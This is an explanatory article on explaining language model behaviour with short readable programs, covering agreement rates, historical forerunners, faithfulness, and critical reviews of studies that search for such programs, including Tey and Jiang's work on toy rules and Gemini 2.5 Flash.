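# Explaining language model behaviour with programs, from toy rules to everyday tasks

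## What it means to describe a language model by a program

A language model is a computer system that takes in text and produces text one fragment at a time, calculating each fragment using billions of numbers set during training. People use language models to answer questions, write software, translate letters and sort messages. Anyone can download the numbers for some models, but a person who reads them learns almost nothing about what the model will do with a particular message, or why it treats two similar messages differently.

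An explanatory program is a short piece of ordinary, readable code that gives the same or nearly the same answers as the model on one stated task. Its purpose is to let a person learn what the model does on that task by reading the code.

### The target, the inputs and the agreement rate

Suppose that a company has a language model sort its customers' messages into "urgent" and "not urgent". Nobody told the model what counts as urgent, and the company would like to know what it treats as urgent in practice. An analyst looks through some of its labels and writes this:

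```python
def label(message):
    text = message.lower()
    if "outage" in text or "log in" in text:
        return "urgent"
    return "not urgent"
```

The analyst then runs the program on 200 messages that she set aside while writing it. The program and the model give the same label to 184 of them. Of the other 16, 11 are messages that only the model labels urgent, such as "your site has been dead since this morning". The program alone labels the remaining five urgent; they contain the word "outage" but come from customers thanking the company for ending one.

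Call the model's labelling the target, `f*`: a function that takes a message `x` and returns a label. Call the program `p`. The input distribution, `X`, is the range of messages for which the analyst claims that the program holds, together with how often each kind of message turns up. The agreement rate is then the probability that program and target give the same output on an input drawn from `X`:

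```
agreement rate of p  =  Pr[ p(x) = f*(x) ],   x drawn from X
```

Nobody can check every possible message, so in practice one counts matches on held-out inputs, which are inputs that played no part in finding the program. Here the program matches on 184 of 200, or 92%. Tey and Jiang set up the problem for language models this way in *Learning Interpretable Code Explanations of LLM Behavior*, and they call the fraction of exact matches the pass rate.

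A good explanatory program reproduces what the model does, including its mistakes. If the model labels a complaint about a font as urgent, the program should too.

The agreement rate also depends on the inputs as much as on the program. Suppose the model labelled 30 of the 200 messages urgent, and the program agreed on 19 of those 30 and on 165 of the other 170, or 92% overall. With the same error rates on each group, the program would agree only about 80% of the time in a week when the model would call half of all messages urgent. The 92% is also less impressive than it looks, because a program that always returned "not urgent" would score 85% on the original 200 messages. There may also be a noise ceiling below 100%, since many models give varying answers to the same message from one run to the next.

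The exceptions matter as much as the rate. Five of them could probably be fixed easily by adding a check for words of thanks. The other eleven are harder to fix because there are so many ways to say that a website is down, and each phrase the analyst adds to the program will catch only a few more cases.

### Forerunners

The idea is older than language models. In an early example, *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling*, Brown, Burton and colleagues (1977) tried to explain schoolchildren's wrong answers in arithmetic. In their experience, pupils follow procedures remarkably well, but often follow the wrong ones. One pupil, given 328 + 917, wrote 1345 instead of 1245. The pupil had correctly carried a 1 out of the units column, but then added it in every later column. The researchers broke addition and subtraction into small subprocedures, stored faulty versions beside the correct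 ones, and had a computer swap in the faulty versions. A diagnosis was a set of faulty subprocedures, or "bugs", that reproduced the pupil's answers when the computer ran it on the same problems.

They also built a game, BUGGY, in which teachers diagnosed a simulated pupil by setting it sums. One team saw 17 + 5 = 13 and tried similar sums, such as 18 + 6. They decided that the pupil was adding the carried digit back into the column it came from. In 17 + 5, for example, 7 + 5 makes 12 and 1 + 2 makes 3, so the pupil would write 3 in the units column. That theory fits both sums but fails on 21 + 39, where it predicts 51 and the simulated pupil answered 15. When the team then tried 51 + 1707, the answer was 21, and they saw that the pupil was adding up all the digits. An input that distinguishes rival programs, such as 21 + 39, is a probe.

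The work grew into a large catalogue of subtraction bugs. Brown and VanLehn later called it an "extensional, ad hoc theory" because it described a pupil's errors as some combination of bugs the researchers had already listed. Such a list can reproduce errors very well without explaining why pupils make these errors and not others.

In the 1990s the target became a neural network. Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* presented TREPAN, an algorithm that queries a network as often as it needs and grows a decision tree, a branching series of tests, to imitate the network's classifications. The paper measured accuracy, the share of test cases a tree got right, separately from fidelity, its term for the agreement rate between tree and network. On heart-disease records the network was right 84.5% of the time and the tree 81.8%, and the two agreed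 on 94.1% of cases. Across four data sets, with every tree limited to 15 branching points, fidelity ranged from 85.7% to 95.9%.

This was useful to auditors because many commercial models are secret. In *Distill-and-Compare*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017) trained a transparent model to imitate a secret model's scores, a step known as distillation. They trained a second transparent model on what happened to the people scored, and compared the two. For COMPAS, a proprietary score for the risk of reoffending, the imitation gave 18- and 19-year-olds a low risk, whereas in the recorded outcomes the risk seemed highest for the young. The imitations were additive models, which sum a separate contribution from each feature, though later work sometimes describes them as decision trees. Short trees supply the contributions, but the researchers chose additive models partly because it is not obvious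 how to compare one decision tree with another. As a check, they tried the method on a published rule for weapon searches that adds three features with weights 3, 1 and 1. The method recovered those weights and gave every other feature a weight of zero.

All these targets took structured inputs, either arithmetic problems or tables with a fixed set of columns (at most 64 in Craven and Shavlik's experiments). A language model, by contrast, can take any text as input.

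### What code adds to prose, and what it costs

The analyst with the support messages could have written the sentence "the model treats service failures as urgent" instead of a program. The sentence has the advantage of covering the dead website, which her program misses. But two readers might disagree about whether a slow page is a service failure, and they can't count the exceptions to the sentence until they agree.

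Brown and colleagues found that the student teachers who played BUGGY could often imitate a bug perfectly but not describe it in words anyone else could follow. They remarked, "Describing bugs in English is surprisingly difficult." One player wrote that the pupil "does not like zero in the bottom", when the bug was that any number minus zero came out as zero.

Code settles such questions because a computer can run it. The program makes a definite prediction for each input, and checking these predictions against the model's answers gives an agreement rate and a list of exceptions. We can also compare two programs line by line. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) takes up the old work on children's arithmetic. It starts from a correct program for a puzzle and looks for a few line edits that make the program produce a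 solver's wrong answer. The edits show where the solver's rule may have departed from the correct one.

A program, unlike a paragraph of English, can stand in for the part of a model it describes. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) used programs to describe single attention heads, the components that set how much a model draws on each earlier word as it processes a text. They replaced some of the heads in GPT-2, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3B with programs and measured how much worse the models became.

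Another reason to prefer code to prose written by a model is that the prose may not match the rule the model uses. *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning* (2026), a study of visual puzzles in which the solver must find the rule that separates two sets of drawings, gives the example of a model whose stated rule is to separate spirals from non-spirals but whose answers depend on some other cue. An executable rule avoids this mismatch because running it produces the answers. In the same study, programs did better on puzzles that called for exact calculation, but natural language did better when the rule involved high-level concepts.

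The main drawback of describing a model with code is that every condition has to be exact. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) investigated odd behaviour in real conversations with models. In one case, Gemma-3-27B told a user that the function call `randomNum(10, 2)` returns numbers from 2 to 9, when it returns 2 to 11. The function's parameters were named `max` and `min`. When the researchers renamed them `a` and `b`, the mistake fell from 26 of 30 responses to 1 of 30. Their explanation is that names which suggest a range trigger the error. Any reader understands this at once, but expressing it as a program would require a test for whether a name suggests a range, with a definite answer for `start`, `limit` and `size`.

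Code also needs a defined input. The analyst's program reads one message. If the model was also given the customer's earlier messages, its label may depend on information that the program doesn't receive, and changing the keywords cannot fix that.

In *The Price of an Explanation*, Duéñez-Guzmán, Dueñez and colleagues (2026) measured how much performance drops when a model must express its solution as code. They used ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. The model gemini-3.5-flash solved 93 of 120 puzzles when it gave the answer grid directly. When it had to supply a program in a domain-specific language (DSL), a small programming language with operations built for one kind of task, the best set-up solved 68. These programs describe the puzzles and not the model, so the drop of 25 reflects the difficulty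 of putting any rule into code, whether or not it is the model's own. On 106 puzzles the search found a program that reproduced every worked example, but at least 38 of those puzzles still went unsolved. Because a program can match every example it was given and still fail on a new input, an agreement rate should be measured on held-out inputs.

### Same answers or same steps

A program can give the same answers as a model without computing them the same way. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, in which the explanation and the model produce the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, in which the steps of the explanation match the model's own mechanisms. The second can be called, more plainly, mechanistic faithfulness. The two call for different evidence. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026),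 behavioural work treats the model as a black box and studies pairs of inputs and outputs, while mechanistic work examines the model's activations and parameters.

Brown and colleagues described two faulty ways of adding. One pupil adds each column, ignores the carries, and writes the number of carries at the front of the answer. Another puts each carried digit to the left of the next digit in the top number, so that a carried 1 turns a 3 into 13. Both pupils get 174 for 38 + 46. The researchers report that the two procedures always give the same answers, an example of what is now called program aliasing. A teacher who sees only the answers may therefore explain a mistake that the pupil is not making.

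*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning, from plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. This is not quite the distinction between behaviour and internals that Tey and Jiang credit to the paper. Jacovi and Goldberg also describe an assumption people make when they infer matching reasoning from matching answers. This Model Assumption, to which the two pupils are a counterexample, is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Jacovi and Goldberg say that existing work takes it for granted, and they leave its merits for later discussion.

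A high rate of agreement between a program and a model does not support the claim that the two perform the same computation. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), who distilled black-box models into decision trees, nevertheless write in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* that a tree which approximates the model well "mirrors the computation performed by the blackbox model". Karvonen and colleagues are more careful and define an explanation as a behavioural claim that experiments can test, without committing to anything about internal computation.

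The behavioural claim is enough for many purposes. The company with the support messages mainly wants to know which customers will wait too long, so it needs correct predictions. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) even defines a faithful explanation as one that helps an observer predict the model on related inputs, so readers need to check which sense of "faithful" a paper uses.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness should be measured in degrees, for particular tasks and regions of the input space, rather than treated as a yes-or-no matter. An explanation simplifies the model, so a critic can always find an input on which the two disagree. An agreement rate over a stated input distribution is roughly this kind of measure, but only for behaviour.

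### Toy rules and naturalistic tasks

Much of the evidence that programs can be recovered from answers comes from toy rules, which are small and synthetic and whose exact program the researcher already has. The standard example is FizzBuzz, a counting game that replaces multiples of 3 and of 5 with special words. Tey and Jiang trained a small code-writing model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, to recover 11 such rules from examples, disguising the output words so that nobody could recognise the game. After training on those same 11 rules, the model matched them on an average of 91% of held-out inputs.

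A naturalistic task is one that people really give to models, usually in free text, and it has no known program. Gemma's misreading of `randomNum` arose in such a task. Tey and Jiang tested their method on a real model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and found programs that agreed with it 87% of the time on whether to buy a house and 72% of the time on which of two numbers it preferred. Those tasks were only partly naturalistic, because the target was a real model but the inputs were still a few numbers. Tey and Jiang leave naturalistic behaviour to future work.

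If a program scores 72% on a toy rule, the search fell short, because a perfect program exists. The same score on a naturalistic task could also be due to a failed search, but it could instead be because the program read the wrong features of the text, the model's answers vary from run to run, or no short program for the behaviour exists. We can't tell which from the score alone.

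## A small example from start to finish

Two students, Tey and Jiang, applied the whole procedure to toy rules and then to a real model in a short report for Stanford's *CS 224R Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They first had a model write programs from examples they supplied. Then they had another model choose its own examples. Finally, they tried the method on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model that newer ones have since surpassed, though most of their evidence comes from toy rules.

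Tey and Jiang used 11 of these rules. One returns the result of a round of rock-paper-scissors, another the season for a given month, and another the type of a triangle from the lengths of its sides. Others count characters in a string or compare two Python dictionaries, which pair names with values. They called every function `solution`. Their disguised rock-paper-scissors program takes "alpha", "beta" and "gamma" as moves and returns "X" for a win, "Y" for a loss and "Z" for a draw.

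### Searching for a program by reinforcement learning

Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct wrote the programs. It is a coding model with 1.5 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. For each rule, the prompt gave the model 100 input-output pairs and the types of the inputs and outputs. The model had to reply with a Python function that turned each input into its output.

Tey and Jiang improved its replies by reinforcement learning, which means scoring a model's outputs and adjusting its parameters so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. The algorithm they chose, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training models to solve mathematics problems. GRPO compares several outputs for the same prompt with one another. Here the group was eight candidate programs for one rule. A computer ran each candidate, and its reward `r`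 was its agreement rate with the hidden program. GRPO then converts each reward into an "advantage":

```
advantage of program i  =  (r_i - mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)
```

Suppose seven of the eight programs match half of the cases and the eighth matches 90%. The mean is 55%, so the eighth program gets an advantage of about +2.6 and the others get about -0.4 each. The algorithm adjusts the model to make the eighth program's code more probable and the other programs' code slightly less probable, with a limit on how much one update can change the model. The model then writes eight new programs and the cycle repeats. An older algorithm, PPO, needs a second model of about the same size to estimate how good a typical answer would be. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves a lot of memory.

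Giving credit for partial matches matters because, if only perfect programs earned a reward, eight flawed candidates would all score zero and the algorithm would have no basis for ranking them. For the same reason, *Selective Left-Shift* (2026), which trains models to write code in less common programming languages, bases the reward on the share of test cases passed.

Before this training, the small model's programs agreed with the hidden rules on an average of 64% of held-out inputs when the prompt contained 10 examples. The average fell to 60% with 25 examples and 47% with 50, probably because long prompts degrade such a small model's output, as Tey and Jiang suggest. After training, the average was 91%. Agreement rose from 34% to 100% on rock-paper-scissors and from 61% to 100% on FizzBuzz. The programs reached 100% on five rules, including two on which the untrained model had already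 done so.

Training on the test rules is a legitimate way to search for programs, because an analyst wants a program for one particular target and only the test inputs need to be new. She would have to train again for each new target. The same training would be a serious fault if the aim were to show that the model had learned a general skill.

The comparison with the untrained model is harder to defend. Training generated eight candidate programs at each of 100 steps, or 800 per rule, while the baseline involved no such search. An analyst with 100 examples could also ask the untrained model for 800 programs, run them all and keep the one that matches best. This would probably help. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and visual problems.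 The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models solved more problems when given many attempts. *DeepSeekMath* reports a milder result, in which training made correct answers more frequent but did not increase the share of problems that the model could solve at least once in many tries.

Some of Tey and Jiang's successes also came very early. The model reached 100% on rock-paper-scissors at step 3 and on FizzBuzz at step 7, when it had written only about 24 and 56 programs respectively. Repeated sampling might have found correct programs just as fast. Training may matter more for the rule that names the season, which peaked at step 35, because GRPO, unlike plain sampling, can build on a program that is half right. We would need the 800-sample baseline to know.

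The 91% is probably too high as well. It averages the best score that each rule reached at any training step, and the best steps range from 1 to 35. The best of many scores tends to be partly luck. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* by choosing their training step on separate validation problems before they ran the tests. Tey and Jiang's paper is also inconsistent about where the reward came from. The main text describes scoring candidates on the 100 examples in the prompt, but a diagram and its caption describe scoring them on the held-out cases. If the diagram is right, the search had access to the test cases. Less seriously, the results table lists the trained model under 10 examples, while the text gives 100.

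### An agent that chooses its own inputs

Someone studying a real model has no ready list of examples and must choose which inputs to try. Tey and Jiang gave this job to LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general-purpose model with 8 billion parameters. It starts with only the types of the hidden function's inputs and outputs. On each turn it chooses some inputs, receives the outputs and writes or revises a program. In the test it had at most five turns.

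They trained this agent with GRPO too, rewarding only the agreement rate of its final program. This time they trained it on rules that were not in the test set. These were 96 synthetic programs, split about evenly between arithmetic, simple conditions, operations on lists and strings, and longer decision trees. The average agreement rate on the 11 test rules rose from 28% to 61%, with gains on every rule. This is better evidence of a learned skill than the 91%, since the agent had not trained on the test rules.

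The table gives the agreement rates in per cent. The small code model's "before" column is its score with 10 examples.

| Toy rule | Code model, before | Code model, after | Agent, before | Agent, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock-paper-scissors | 34 | 100 | 0 | 67 |
| Grade calculator | 39 | 52 | 32 | 45 |
| Triangle type | 91 | 100 | 66 | 74 |
| Season from month | 87 | 100 | 34 | 94 |
| FizzBuzz | 61 | 100 | 25 | 56 |
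| Categorise number | 100 | 100 | 33 | 56 |
| Dictionary lookup | 80 | 96 | 33 | 36 |
| Count pattern | 67 | 86 | 22 | 67 |
| Dictionary overlap | 30 | 88 | 42 | 62 |
| Character counter | 69 | 87 | 0 | 69 |
| Sequence checker | 46 | 94 | 25 | 45 |
| Average | 64 | 91 | 28 | 61 |

Tey and Jiang report that after training, the agent more often tried edge cases such as 0, -1 and the empty list, and used later turns to test a specific guess instead of rewriting its code from scratch. It produced its best program on turn 4 or 5 for eight of the 11 rules, compared with four before training. These changes fit their view that it had learned to refine its guesses. But part of the gain may have come from learning to submit working code. The untrained agent scored 0% on rock-paper-scissors, where a program that always returned "Z" should match about a third of rounds, so its code probably crashed or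 returned the wrong labels.

The agent's scores also make it look better than it is, because each is the score of its best program from any of the five turns. An analyst without an answer key would not know which program was best.

The two experiments differ in too many ways for the gap between 91% and 61% to show how hard it is to choose informative inputs, though Tey and Jiang write that it "quantifies the difficulty of the probing problem". One experiment used a code specialist, and the other used a general model as the agent. The code specialist trained on the test rules themselves, for 100 steps that adjusted all its parameters, whereas the agent trained on other rules, for 60 steps that adjusted only a small set of added parameters. Even before training, the code specialist averaged 64% with 10 supplied examples, slightly more than the trained agent. The agent may have chosen poor inputs,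 or it may just have been worse at writing Python. To measure how much harder probing makes the task, one would keep the same trained agent and replace the inputs it chose with an equal number of supplied ones.

### Right structure, wrong thresholds

Both models did poorly on the grade calculator, which turns marks into letter grades. After training, the code model reached 52% and the agent 45%. According to Tey and Jiang, the programs usually had the right form, a chain of comparisons, but the wrong cut-offs. One program gave an A for 90 marks or more, when the hidden rule required 93.

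Suppose the examples include a mark of 88 that earned a B and a mark of 95 that earned an A. Any cut-off from 89 to 95 fits both, so a model may guess 90, a common cut-off in American schools. An agent that can ask questions could try 91, then 93, then 92, and find that an A starts at 93. A program needs every boundary to be this precise, and an example far from a boundary doesn't help locate it.

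Yet slips this small don't explain the scores. If the test marks were spread evenly from 0 to 100, a program that awarded an A for 90, 91 and 92 would get about 3% of cases wrong. Four boundaries that were each three marks out would make it wrong in about 12%, but the code model's program was wrong 48% of the time. Either the cut-offs were much further out, or the test marks clustered near the boundaries, or the program missed a condition. The paper's appendix lists a similar program that takes two numbers and gives the lowest grade whenever the second is below 75, however high the first. A program that ignored the second number would look like a sensible grading scale but fail often. The appendix program can't be exactly the version in the error analysis, though, because its top grade starts at 90.

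The grade calculator also complicates the paper's finding that training helped most on the hardest rules. Tey and Jiang report a rise from 46% to 94% on "complex decision trees", the level where the appendix lists its grading program. But an average of 94% can't include a score of 52% unless at least seven other rules scored 100%, and only five did.

### Two rules for Gemini 2.5 Flash

For the real model, Tey and Jiang went back to supplying the examples. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether to buy a house, given its cost, its size in square feet and its distance to school. Separately, they asked it to pick its favourite of two numbers. Slightly condensed, these are the programs they found:

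```python
def buy_house(cost, sqft, distance):
    return "yes" if cost < 150000 and sqft > 1000 and distance > 0.2 else "no"

def favourite_number(pair):
    return pair[1]   # the second number
```

Their agreement rates are 87% for the house and 72% for the number. Each rate comes from 100 test cases, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 79 to 92% for the house and 62 to 80% for the number.

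The number program's agreement rate is the share of pairs in which Gemini picked the second number. Random guessing would give 50%, so 72% is too high to be chance. Tey and Jiang attribute it to a recency bias, a preference for whatever comes last. But they don't report the score of an obvious alternative, "return the larger number". The two rules give the same answer whenever the larger number comes second, so a preference for larger numbers could also explain the 72% if that happened often enough in their pairs.

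Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) later ran almost exactly this comparison in *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*. They drew 200 numbers between 0 and 999, made 200 pairs and showed Gemini 2.5 Flash each pair in both orders, with 50 different wordings of the question. Showing both orders separates the effect of size from the effect of position. Gemini picked the larger number 70% of the time and the first-listed number 59% of the time. On these comparisons, "return the larger number" would match Gemini's choice 70% of the time and "return the second number" only 41%, worse than guessing.

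A preference for larger numbers could have produced Tey and Jiang's 72% on its own only if nearly all of their pairs listed the smaller number first. If Gemini picked the larger number 70% of the time whatever the order, "return the second number" would score 50% on pairs in random order and 70% if every pair were ascending. Randomly generated pairs are unlikely to be nearly all ascending unless some step in the code sorted them. Scoring both programs on only the pairs where the larger number came first would show whether the preference explains the result, because the two rules always disagree on those pairs.

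The other possibility is that both studies are right about their own prompts. Blumer and colleagues found that the wording changed the strength of Gemini's preferences by more than chance could explain, and that the effect was greater for numbers than for names of people or cities. In an earlier set of comparisons, they asked which of two numbers Gemini would "put first", and the answers fitted a single ranking almost perfectly. When they asked which it would "personally fancy", a third of the answers contradicted even the best-fitting ranking. Tey and Jiang's prompt, which asked Gemini to "pick your favorite one", is not among the 50, so the program may describe a real preference for the second number, but at most in Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers to that one sentence. Such a preference would be unusual, because prompts phrased as commands seemed to push Gemini towards the first option.

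The house program has a higher score, but one of its conditions looks odd: it rejects a cheap, spacious house 0.1 miles from the school (assuming the distances are in miles) and accepts the same house 50 miles away. Most families would want the opposite. Gemini may really have advised against living next to a school, perhaps because of noise or traffic. Or the condition may have stayed in the program because the search rewards only agreement, which the condition barely affects. If the distances in the test ran evenly from 0 to 5 miles, only about four houses in 100 would be within 0.2 miles, and some of those would fail on price or size anyway. The condition might then change one or two answers, or none.

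It would help to delete the distance condition and score the program again. If the rate hardly changes, the 87% is no evidence for that condition. Another check is to take houses that pass on price and size, change only the distance, and see whether Gemini's answer changes at 0.2. The price and size thresholds can be tested the same way, and may be as badly placed as those in the grade calculator. Tey and Jiang conclude that Gemini "applies a conjunctive rule with specific thresholds", but a rule based on price per square foot might match its answers equally well. If Gemini turned down most of the houses, a program that always returned "no" might also do as well.

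Neither program has to read free text. If an estate agent's listing described the house as "a short walk from the primary school", there would be no `distance` to compare with 0.2.

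## Turning free text into something a program can read

Before the house program can run on that listing, someone has to decide how many miles "a short walk" is. Toy rules don't need this step because their inputs are already numbers, which Python can divide and compare. FizzBuzz takes a whole number, and the grade calculator takes marks. A customer's message, by contrast, is a string of characters. Python can measure its length, split it at the spaces or search it for a word, but it has no built-in operation for detecting whether the customer is angry.

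Before looking for a program that explains a model's behaviour on free text, an analyst has to choose which properties of the text to record, how to reduce the model's reply to a label or score, and which operations the program may use. Any of these choices can prevent her from finding the right explanation.

### Recording features of the text

A feature is a function that takes a text and returns a number or a yes-or-no value. Code can compute many features quickly. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026), a study of Estonian exams, uses 108 per essay: 53 grammatical, 20 lexical, 12 that need no real linguistic analysis, and 23 based on spelling and grammar checkers. The study used them to predict experts' marks, but an analyst could also use them to explain a model's marks. The features cover vocabulary, syntax, spelling,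 punctuation and layout, so if a model marks an essay down for contradicting itself, no program that uses only these features can reproduce that directly. The program might still predict the lower mark if muddled essays also tend to contain more spelling mistakes, but the analyst would then reach the wrong explanation.

A researcher can have a language model propose features after reading the texts. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin, 2026) does this by comparing texts. A model reads two texts at a time, lists how they differ, and marks which text is stronger on each difference. A second model call merges differently worded descriptions into a shared list of features. The results go into a table with a row for each comparison and a column for each feature. Each entry is +1 if the model marked the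 first text as stronger, -1 if it marked the second, and 0 if it did not mention the feature. A statistical model then converts the table into a score for each text on each feature.

In a test on 200 artificial cover letters planted with 16 qualities, such as years of experience, the method recovered all 16 for $3.45. GPT-5.4, which looked for features in the whole set of letters at once, recovered 13 for $0.26.

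A model's answer can depend partly on things outside the text. When Arnaudo and colleagues had four models judge pairs of school essays, the order of the essays affected the verdicts, and the direction and size of the effect varied by model. The largest effect they report would lead a model to choose by position about 93% of the time between two equally good essays. A program that receives the two essays but not their order can't reproduce this effect.

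### Reducing the reply to a label or score

The agreement rate counts identical outputs, and two free replies are almost never identical. Suppose a model answers the question about the house with "I'd walk away unless they drop the price". That could count as a no, a conditional yes or a category of its own. The analyst can avoid the problem by making the model answer yes or no, but it may then decide differently than it would if it could hedge. She can also let it reply freely and sort the replies into categories afterwards, by hand or with another model. Sorting mistakes will then create false disagreements between program and target, or hide real ones.

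In the essay study, four models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.6 Flash) had to pick the better essay in each pair, then list the qualities in which it was better. Each model judged 2,000 pairs drawn from 100 essays in each of two collections. The choices were quite regular. A forecast that added up each essay's feature scores had 72 to 85% less squared error on held-out pairs than one that always gave both essays even odds.

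The listed reasons were much less regular. Predictions of whether the model would cite a feature had only 3 to 23% less error when they used the gap between the two essays on that feature than when they assumed a fixed citation rate for each feature. The features came from these reasons, which is grounds for caution about the features' names. The fitted scores are also not yet a program, because they cover only those 100 essays. Scoring a new essay would require comparing it with essays that already have scores.

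The agreement rate also depends on how finely the analyst codes the output. Suppose a model marks 100 essays from 1 to 5, and a program gives one mark less than the model on 40 of them and matches it on the rest, for an agreement rate of 60%. If the analyst recodes the marks as pass or fail, and the program and model agree on whether each of those 40 essays passes, the agreement rate rises to 100%, although the program is no better than before.

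### Four languages for rules

The table shows how four kinds of language might express the condition that a customer is polite.

| Language | The condition | What stays opaque |
|---|---|---|
| Domain-specific language | `has_any(text, POLITE_WORDS)` | Why the designer chose these operations and words |
| Ordinary Python | A function that counts greetings, thanks and insults | Little, as long as the function is short |
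| Decision trees over coded features | `courtesy(text) > 0.4`, followed by other tests | How hundreds of features combine |
| Conditions judged by a language model | `ask("Is the tone polite?", text)` | How the judging model arrives at its answer |

The designer of a DSL decides in advance what a rule can mention. This suits coloured-grid puzzles because much of what happens in them is moving, rotating and recolouring shapes. Nobody has a comparable list of operations for text. Wang, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Interpretable Learners*, point out that designing good operations takes expertise and that each data set needs its own. A small language makes the search faster and the programs shorter, but some of the programs' content may just be stored elsewhere. The rule in the first row fits on one line because the list of polite words is kept outside it.

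Python has no such limit, since it can express anything a computer can calculate. In principle, a Python program could reproduce a language model exactly, including its billions of numbers. The difficulty is length, because only conditions about characters and words are short in Python, and rare exceptions soon make the program longer.

Poesia and Sampaio (2025), in *Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models*, tried to find out how far code can go when a language model writes it. Their LeaPR models (for "learned programmatic representations") combine Python functions, each of which turns an input into a number, with decision trees that compare those numbers with thresholds. One of their two algorithms starts with a tree that has a single leaf, or end point, and repeats these steps:

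1. Find the leaf that accounts for the most error.
2. Show a language model the tests that lead to this leaf and, where possible, some examples that ended up there with their labels.
3. Have it write new feature functions that might tell those examples apart.
4. Keep the function and threshold that separate them best, and split the leaf in two.

After up to 1,000 rounds, they train a random forest on the collected features. The forest combines the predictions of 500 decision trees.

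In chess, LeaPR models were trained on 200,000 positions to predict White's chance of winning as calculated by Stockfish, a chess engine. The best model's predictions had a correlation of 0.81 with Stockfish's. A random forest that received only the piece on each square reached 0.31, and a large neural network trained on 50 million positions reached 0.80. Features written as code can therefore capture a great deal, but a single chess model used up to 50,000 lines of feature code. Although each function is readable, few people will read all of them and then follow 500 trees.

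Each function has a one-line description, which helps only if it is accurate. One chess feature is described as "weighted sum of attackers near each king". Its code counts only pieces attacking the king's own square, that is, pieces giving check, so it returns zero in most positions. A reader who relied on the description would think threats around the king affect the model's behaviour.

The chess results also show how much the choice of output matters. The model with the correlation of 0.81 picked the same best move as Stockfish only 17% of the time, while another LeaPR model, with a correlation of 0.79, did so 34% of the time.

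Poesia and Sampaio trained LeaPR models to tell AI-written passages from human ones. The best scored 98.8 on F1, which combines the share of flagged texts that are AI-written with the share of AI-written texts that are flagged. A specialised neural detector scored 99.0. Two of the three features that mattered most were the share of quotation marks that are curly and the share of characters inside parentheses. People nearly always used one style of quotation mark throughout a text, while AI-written texts often mixed styles. Code can measure this cue exactly, but the cue is unrelated to what the texts mean and would disappear if an editor made the quotation marks uniform. Because the labels were the true authorship rather than a language model's judgement, LeaPR shows what these programs can express but does not yet explain any language model.

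Wang and colleagues took the opposite approach with LLM-Symbolic Programs. Their language has only three elements: the input, a branch, and a call to a language model with an instruction in English. In that style, the analyst's program for support messages might look like this:

```python
def label(message):
    if ask("Does the customer report that something has stopped working?", message):
        if ask("Has it since been fixed?", message):
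            return "not urgent"
        return "urgent"
    return "not urgent"
```

It should handle the dead website and the thank-you messages, which her keyword program got wrong.

To build such a program, a learner model looks at labelled examples and writes a rule that sorts them into branches. It then writes a further rule for the branch with the most errors. Wang and colleagues tested this on IL-Bench, a set of 16 classification tasks that models can't solve without learning from examples. On the nine text tasks, GPT-3.5, which has since been superseded, both wrote and ran the programs. They averaged 78.5% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the best of five methods that search for a good prompt.

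That average combines two different results. On three tasks with symbolic inputs such as "x1=A2; x2=B1", the programs averaged 98.6%. On six tasks with written descriptions of birds, they averaged 68.5%, where guessing among the two to four species would give 25 to 50%. The lower score may be due to the rules or to the inputs. GPT-4 wrote the descriptions from photographs, and if it left out the shape of a beak, a rule about beak shape could not work.

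Conditions in English can also feed into a weighted sum instead of a tree. *Explaining Datasets in Words* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) fits statistical models whose features are statements such as "discusses the U.S. Election", which a language model marks as true or false for each text. The paper applies this method to votes in which people chose between answers from Llama 3 70B and Claude 3 Opus. Llama did better on open-ended questions and worse on questions that were technical or contained code.

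They also sorted people's requests to ChatGPT into topics. A standard word-counting method described one topic as "ar prompt description detailed", while theirs produced "requesting graphic design prompts". Their method is slower because it needs a model call to check each candidate statement against each text, so testing 100 statements on 1,000 texts takes 100,000 calls.

### Short in one language, long in another

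Whether a behaviour has a short program depends on the language. Suppose a model recommends an essay for a prize whenever it has at least eight of 15 qualities. With the qualities recorded as ones and zeros, the Python is one line:

```python
return sum(qualities) >= 8
```

A decision tree that checks one quality at a time needs 12,870 leaves. For an essay with exactly eight of the 15 qualities, the tree must confirm all eight before returning "yes", because an essay with only seven gets a "no". Two essays with different sets of eight must therefore end at different leaves, and there are 6,435 ways to choose eight qualities from 15. By the same argument, the essays that lack exactly eight qualities need another 6,435 leaves for "no". A tree that stops as soon as it finds eight qualities present or eight absent has exactly 12,870 leaves.

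The rule becomes easy again if several trees can vote, since 15 trees that each check one quality are enough. *On the Trade-off between the Number of Nodes and the Number of Trees in a Random Forest* (2023) proves that fewer trees are enough if each is allowed to grow larger. With two fewer trees, for example, the size of each only needs to grow in proportion to the square of the number of features.

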